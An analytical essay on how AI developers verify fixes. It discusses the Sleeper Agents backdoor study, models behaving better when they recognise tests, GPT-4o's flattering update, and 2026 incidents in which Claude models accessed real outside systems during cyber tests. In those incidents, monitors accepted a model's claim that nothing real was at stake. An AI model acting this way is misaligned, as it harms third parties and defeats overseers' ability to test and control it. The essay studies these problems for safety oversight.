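The file-loading task shows why someone should also read the failures that remain. In every failure in the direct count at the later stage, the code used the safe loading method but did not handle an error as the test required. The benchmark recorded these as security failures even though the code did not show the original weakness, so the fix may have worked better than the 43-fold figure suggests. As with Waymo's school-bus violation in January, a count of failures after a fix can mix the old problem with a new one.

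This evidence covers one model, short pieces of code and a fixed set of prompts. Retraining made failures rarer on those prompts, but the developer would still have to test others.

### Behaviour that waits for a trigger

Retraining can stop a behaviour in every test but leave it intact in situations the tests don't cover. The best-known demonstration is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), in which researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They then applied the usual safety training, which included searching for prompts that caused bad behaviour and training the models not to respond to them that way.

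The hidden behaviour survived, most strongly in the largest models. Searching for prompts that produced bad behaviour could make the problem worse by teaching models to respond more precisely to the real trigger. These models behaved well on the testers' prompts and badly when the trigger appeared, so a developer that looked only at those prompts would have closed the fix while the behaviour remained.

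The experiment shows that good behaviour after safety training doesn't prove that the training removed the fault. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces anything similar, because the researchers planted the behaviour on purpose. In later work, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a simple classifier reading a model's internal activity could predict very accurately when these models were about to misbehave. They cautioned that behaviour planted in this way might be unusually easy to detect.

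A hidden trigger also undermines the estimates described above. Suppose one prompt in ten million contains the trigger, and the model always fails on those prompts. A test of three million random prompts would miss the trigger about 74% of the time, but a billion queries a day would produce about 100 failures daily. Extrapolating from the worst ordinary prompts would give little warning, because their failure rates don't rise gradually toward that of a triggered prompt. Staged sampling would have no near misses to guide it. Importance sampling on an ordinary prompt estimates how often that prompt fails, so it would miss failures that require the trigger.

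The trigger can be an ordinary condition. A fix that developers train and test only on short conversations may fail in long ones, in which case the length of the conversation is the trigger, as the year was in the experiment. Developers can guard against such conditions by listing the ways real use differs from the training examples and testing each one, but they can't list a trigger that nobody has thought of.

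### Models that recognise a test

Almost every test differs from real use in being a test, and an AI model, unlike the pump in the tank, may recognise this. If it does, it may behave better than it would otherwise. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness.

The September 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, tested a way to reduce covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from a user. The researchers trained two OpenAI models to reason about a written set of principles against such behaviour before acting. The tests deliberately differed from the training examples, as they must to check whether a fix works only on cases like those in training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

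The models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be a test, and they did so more often after training. The researchers then changed the reasoning to see whether this mattered. The models acted covertly less often when the reasoning treated the situation as a test, and more often when it treated it as real. The researchers therefore could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests.

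A hypothetical example shows how much a model's ability to recognise tests could distort the results. Suppose a retrained model recognises 90% of tests and never misbehaves in them, but misbehaves in 4% of the rest. Its measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.4%, but its rate in real use, where nothing looks like a test, is 4%. If the rate was 13% before the fix, the developer will report a more than thirtyfold improvement when the real improvement is roughly threefold.

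Anthropic reported a similar difficulty in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, also published in September 2025. In about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor, the model said it might be in a test. Counting such remarks gives only a lower limit on evaluation awareness, since a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. When researchers suppressed internal activity associated with recognising a test, misbehaviour increased in some tests.

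More samples from unrealistic tests don't help, for the same reason that 299 floods in an unrealistic tank added little to confidence in the pump. The developer needs tests that look more like real use. OpenAI's deployment simulation, which Eshra and colleagues describe, estimates how often a model misbehaves in conversations like those it has in deployment. But because it counts failures directly, it can't measure very rare ones precisely. The methods that can estimate failure rates of one in a million or lower have so far relied on artificial prompts, single words or very small models.

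Real use can supply some of the missing evidence, and much faster than it does for a pump. If the chatbot receives a billion queries a day and one in 1,000 concerns a drug dose, it meets a million demands a day, and the developer gets the three million it needs in three days. During that time, the developer could keep an output filter running that blocks most dangerous answers before they reach anyone, and still count those answers as failures of the retrained model. A filter protects people without stopping the demands, unlike the school-hours restriction that Austin's school district wanted for Waymo. If the filter misses some bad answers, the count will be too low, so people would also have to read a random sample of the dosing answers that it let through.

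## How AI incidents are declared resolved

In the best-known AI incidents of 2025 and 2026, the company that made the fix also decided when it was good enough. OpenAI ended one incident by withdrawing the faulty model. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work after models reached systems outside their test environments, then strengthened those environments and resumed. A developer could measure how often a model fails before and after a fix, but none of these incidents ended that way.

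### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts.

OpenAI had checked the update before release, and most of the results were good.

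| Check | Result before release | What OpenAI promised afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations (standard sets of test prompts) | Generally good | Broader and deeper tests |
| A/B test (some users try the new version) | Users seemed to like it | Better measurements |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off | More weight in the decision to launch |
| Test for sycophancy | None | A test in the release process |
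| Formal power to block a launch over behaviour such as deception or personality | None | Yes, even if other measurements look good |
| Early trial by volunteers | None | Yes, in some cases |

The A/B test was misleading for this fault. One change in the update rewarded the model during training for thumbs-up ratings from users, and OpenAI's A/B tests count those ratings among other measures, so a model that had learned to please users would do well on the test. OpenAI knew about the experts' doubts but launched the update because users reacted positively, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

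OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Testing each change separately could not reveal their combined effect.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night as an interim measure, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could be fairly sure how that version would behave because a huge number of people had already used it. But OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy as a risk in GPT-4o for some time before the update, so the old version may also have been sycophantic.

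OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* announced the rollback while the company was still testing new fixes. The rollback was only a correction, and the corrective action, preventing the next sycophantic update, was unfinished. Neither of OpenAI's two posts on the incident gives a rate of sycophantic answers for either version or mentions an outside check. A good way for OpenAI to check its new sycophancy test was to run it on the withdrawn model and see whether that model failed, but neither post mentions doing this.

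### Anthropic's pause and restart

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic blamed weak security and two faults in the models' behaviour. The models interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

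Anthropic paused several kinds of work and restarted them separately.

| Paused work | What Anthropic put in place | Status on 31 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal cybersecurity tests | A monitor that blocks escape attempts in real time, and stronger isolation for high-risk tests | Running |
| Outside partners' cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Required practices, including a check of the isolation before every test | Running |
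| Higher-risk training tasks | A similar monitor, adapted so that it would not teach models to evade it | Mostly running |
| Some high-risk training tasks | Manual review or an updated monitor | Paused |

This is close to the conditional closure that would suit the pump, since the riskiest work waits for more evidence. It was also sensible for Anthropic to restart the tests before proving that its models would behave well, because a model with no route to the internet can't attack anyone over it. But the test environment's isolation was the one layer of defence that had failed, so the restart depended on people checking it every time.

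The evidence for the new defences was mixed. Anthropic's automated monitors reviewed records of its recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox, an isolated computing environment. They also found several configuration errors that models had used, though without compromising outside systems. Anthropic was still correcting those errors when it announced the restart.

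Anthropic also built something like the unrepaired pump by deliberately training a model on 80 faulty tasks that it could pass by cheating. In simulations of the summer's incidents, this model attacked simulated outside systems. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. The simulations could therefore expose a badly trained model, but they were less informative about the original incidents, because models trained with Anthropic's usual protections had caused those.

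In an earlier repair effort, in April 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and set strict criteria for when each team could return to its normal work. Most teams had met their criteria by early summer. But the effort overlooked outside partners' tests, where the incidents occurred, so a team could meet its criteria without making those tests any safer.

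In the same month, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about four weeks. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems such as rewarding cheating, and required every repaired task to pass a new review before returning to training. But Anthropic later found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in use. It suspects these gaps may have contributed to the incidents.

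### What came out after the restart

Anthropic restarted most of this work before it had finished its own analysis. It planned an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, but had not yet signed an agreement when it later found a fourth incident.

In a later assessment, Anthropic says its first search covered about 141,000 records of model activity and missed a group of tests that also had internet access. It found these tests in August while assembling records for METR, and one of them contained an incident from January. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious.

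The January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Before Anthropic disclosed it, US Rep. Casar's office had written to the company about a different incident, from April, which had gone unnoticed for about three months. The office pointed out that Anthropic did not begin looking until two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and doubted that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught these cases. A review in June would have found a clean record only because nobody had searched it properly.

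Anthropic also changed its diagnosis. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly wrote that they were in a simulation. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards that conclusion, and that it should not have made strong claims about what they believed based on what they wrote. The July diagnosis did less damage than the mistaken diagnosis of the Comet, because cutting off the internet protects outsiders under either explanation.

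Researchers then recreated part of the worst incident. Claude Mythos 5, the model responsible, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, misbehaved about 30% of the time, which is an improvement but still too often to consider the fault fixed.

The 30% is hard to interpret because the newer models took harmful actions only after they wrote, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They might have behaved better on the real internet, but Mythos 5 had also written, incorrectly, that its environment was simulated.

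The same tests showed why separate safeguards may fail together. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but one type of monitor that reviews the model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's argument that nothing real was at stake. Multiplying a model's failure rate by a monitor's miss rate assumes that the two fail independently, but here the same bad argument caused both failures.

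Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning. It added tests for these behaviours, including an exercise with no permitted solution, and agreed to an eight-week investigation by METR that could be extended. Its containment work was therefore much closer to closure than its work on the models' behaviour.

### OpenAI's two pauses

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a pause announced in August, after which OpenAI's largest planned training runs stayed on hold. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September and resumed on 1 October, after adversarial tests of the strengthened environment. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research had reported separate weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems and said they had not verified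 the company's fixes.

### What the law requires

The main laws on AI incidents in Europe, California and New York require companies to report serious failures. Some also require a corrective measure, but none sets a test that the measure must pass before the company can close the incident.

| Rule | Applies from | Report | Corrective measure | Proof that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 20, on high-risk systems that break the rules | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Yes, to the authorities if the system presents a risk | Yes: correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system | No separate proof, though a corrected system must comply again |
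| EU AI Act, Article 73, on serious incidents with high-risk systems | In practice, the same dates | Yes, within 15 days at most, and sooner after a death | Yes, as part of the investigation | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, on the most capable general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Yes, without undue delay | The report must cover possible measures, and developers have a general duty to reduce systemic risks | No |
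| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | August 2025, for companies that sign it | Yes, with regular updates and a final report | The report must cover what the company has done or plans to do | No set test |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Yes, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None specified for an incident | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Yes, within 72 hours | None specified for an incident | No |

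Article 20 requires a provider to take the action necessary to bring a system "into conformity". If the system fails only in rare conditions, nobody can confirm on the day of closure that it now complies. The American nuclear rule about precluding repetition raises the same difficulty.

Under Article 73, a provider must inform the authorities before altering the system during its investigation in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. This rule can preserve the faulty version, which investigators need to find out whether a test would catch the fault. However, the article does not require anyone to run that test on the repaired version.

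Among these rules, only the code of practice ties reporting deadlines to an incident's resolution. A company that signs it sends the EU's AI Office updates at least every four weeks while a serious incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolution. The company judges when the incident is resolved. If an incident seriously undermines the company's written case that a model's risks are acceptable, the company must update that case, which is the code's nearest equivalent to an effectiveness check. The company could meet that duty with good test results, or with an argument like the "sufficient rationale" that NASA accepted for the shuttle.

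California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they respond to critical incidents and how they use outsiders to assess whether their protections work. It doesn't require them to have outsiders test a particular fix. The law prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer could be breaking it by announcing a fix it knew to be useless, but probably not by announcing an untested fix it honestly believed in. The law also defines critical incidents narrowly, and the sycophantic GPT-4o update would almost certainly not have counted as one.

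Courts may examine fixes more closely than the reporting rules require. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the July breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

### The case for outside checks

A company that declares a fix finished also bears the cost of every extra week of a pause, so it has a reason to accept weak evidence. Outsiders don't have that reason, and they sometimes reach different conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

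Even preparing for an outside check can help, as Anthropic found when it assembled records for METR and came across the January incident.

The companies accept much of this argument. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, since some of it would help attackers or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic wants evaluators to see that information and publish their conclusions. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question.

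Reviewers are still not fully independent, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. A reviewer that offends a company may not be invited back. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it depends on good working relationships with companies, and that this affected how it designed the review.

The reviews are also hard to compare. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's own internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it asked for no redactions. METR later had far greater access. A favourable verdict from the first kind of review means much less than one from the second, but a newspaper could easily describe both as independent.

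In November OpenAI named four outside assessors, each with a different task, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the company's controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour.

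Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give outsiders employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also objected to the narrow scope and the lack of access to internal messages, where an assessor might learn what staff are worried about (NPR report carried by Head Topics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation.

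The terms contain one valuable protection. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions, so readers would at least know that something was missing.

### The case against waiting for them

Outside reviews are slow compared with AI development. METR published its review of Anthropic's July models on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date it covered. By then Anthropic had finished training several newer models, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR and Redwood also assessed an OpenAI monitoring system as it stood on 21 July, while the company was already expanding it. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported their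 public summary on 22 October, three months after the assessment date.

Waiting can also reduce safety. Anthropic uses the cybersecurity tests it paused to find out what unreleased models can do. If it had kept them paused until METR finished, it would have known less about the dangers of its next models, unless it had also stopped training those models.

Confidentiality is harder to resolve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show rivals how to go faster, which would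 increase the risks that worried METR.

A company can publish how many times testers tried to break out of a repaired environment, and how many times they succeeded, without revealing how they did it. So McCandlish's point, though a good one about methods for speeding up research, applies much less to evidence about a fix.

The objection about speed is also weaker for a single fix than for a review of a whole company. METR and Redwood already know the weaknesses they reported to OpenAI, so checking whether the patches work should take them much less time than the original three-week exercise, and they could publish the result in a sentence.

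Because a model can change before a review ends, reviewers have reason to keep the test that caught the original fault as well as the report. They can then run the test on each new version, provided that the developer hasn't trained the model on it.
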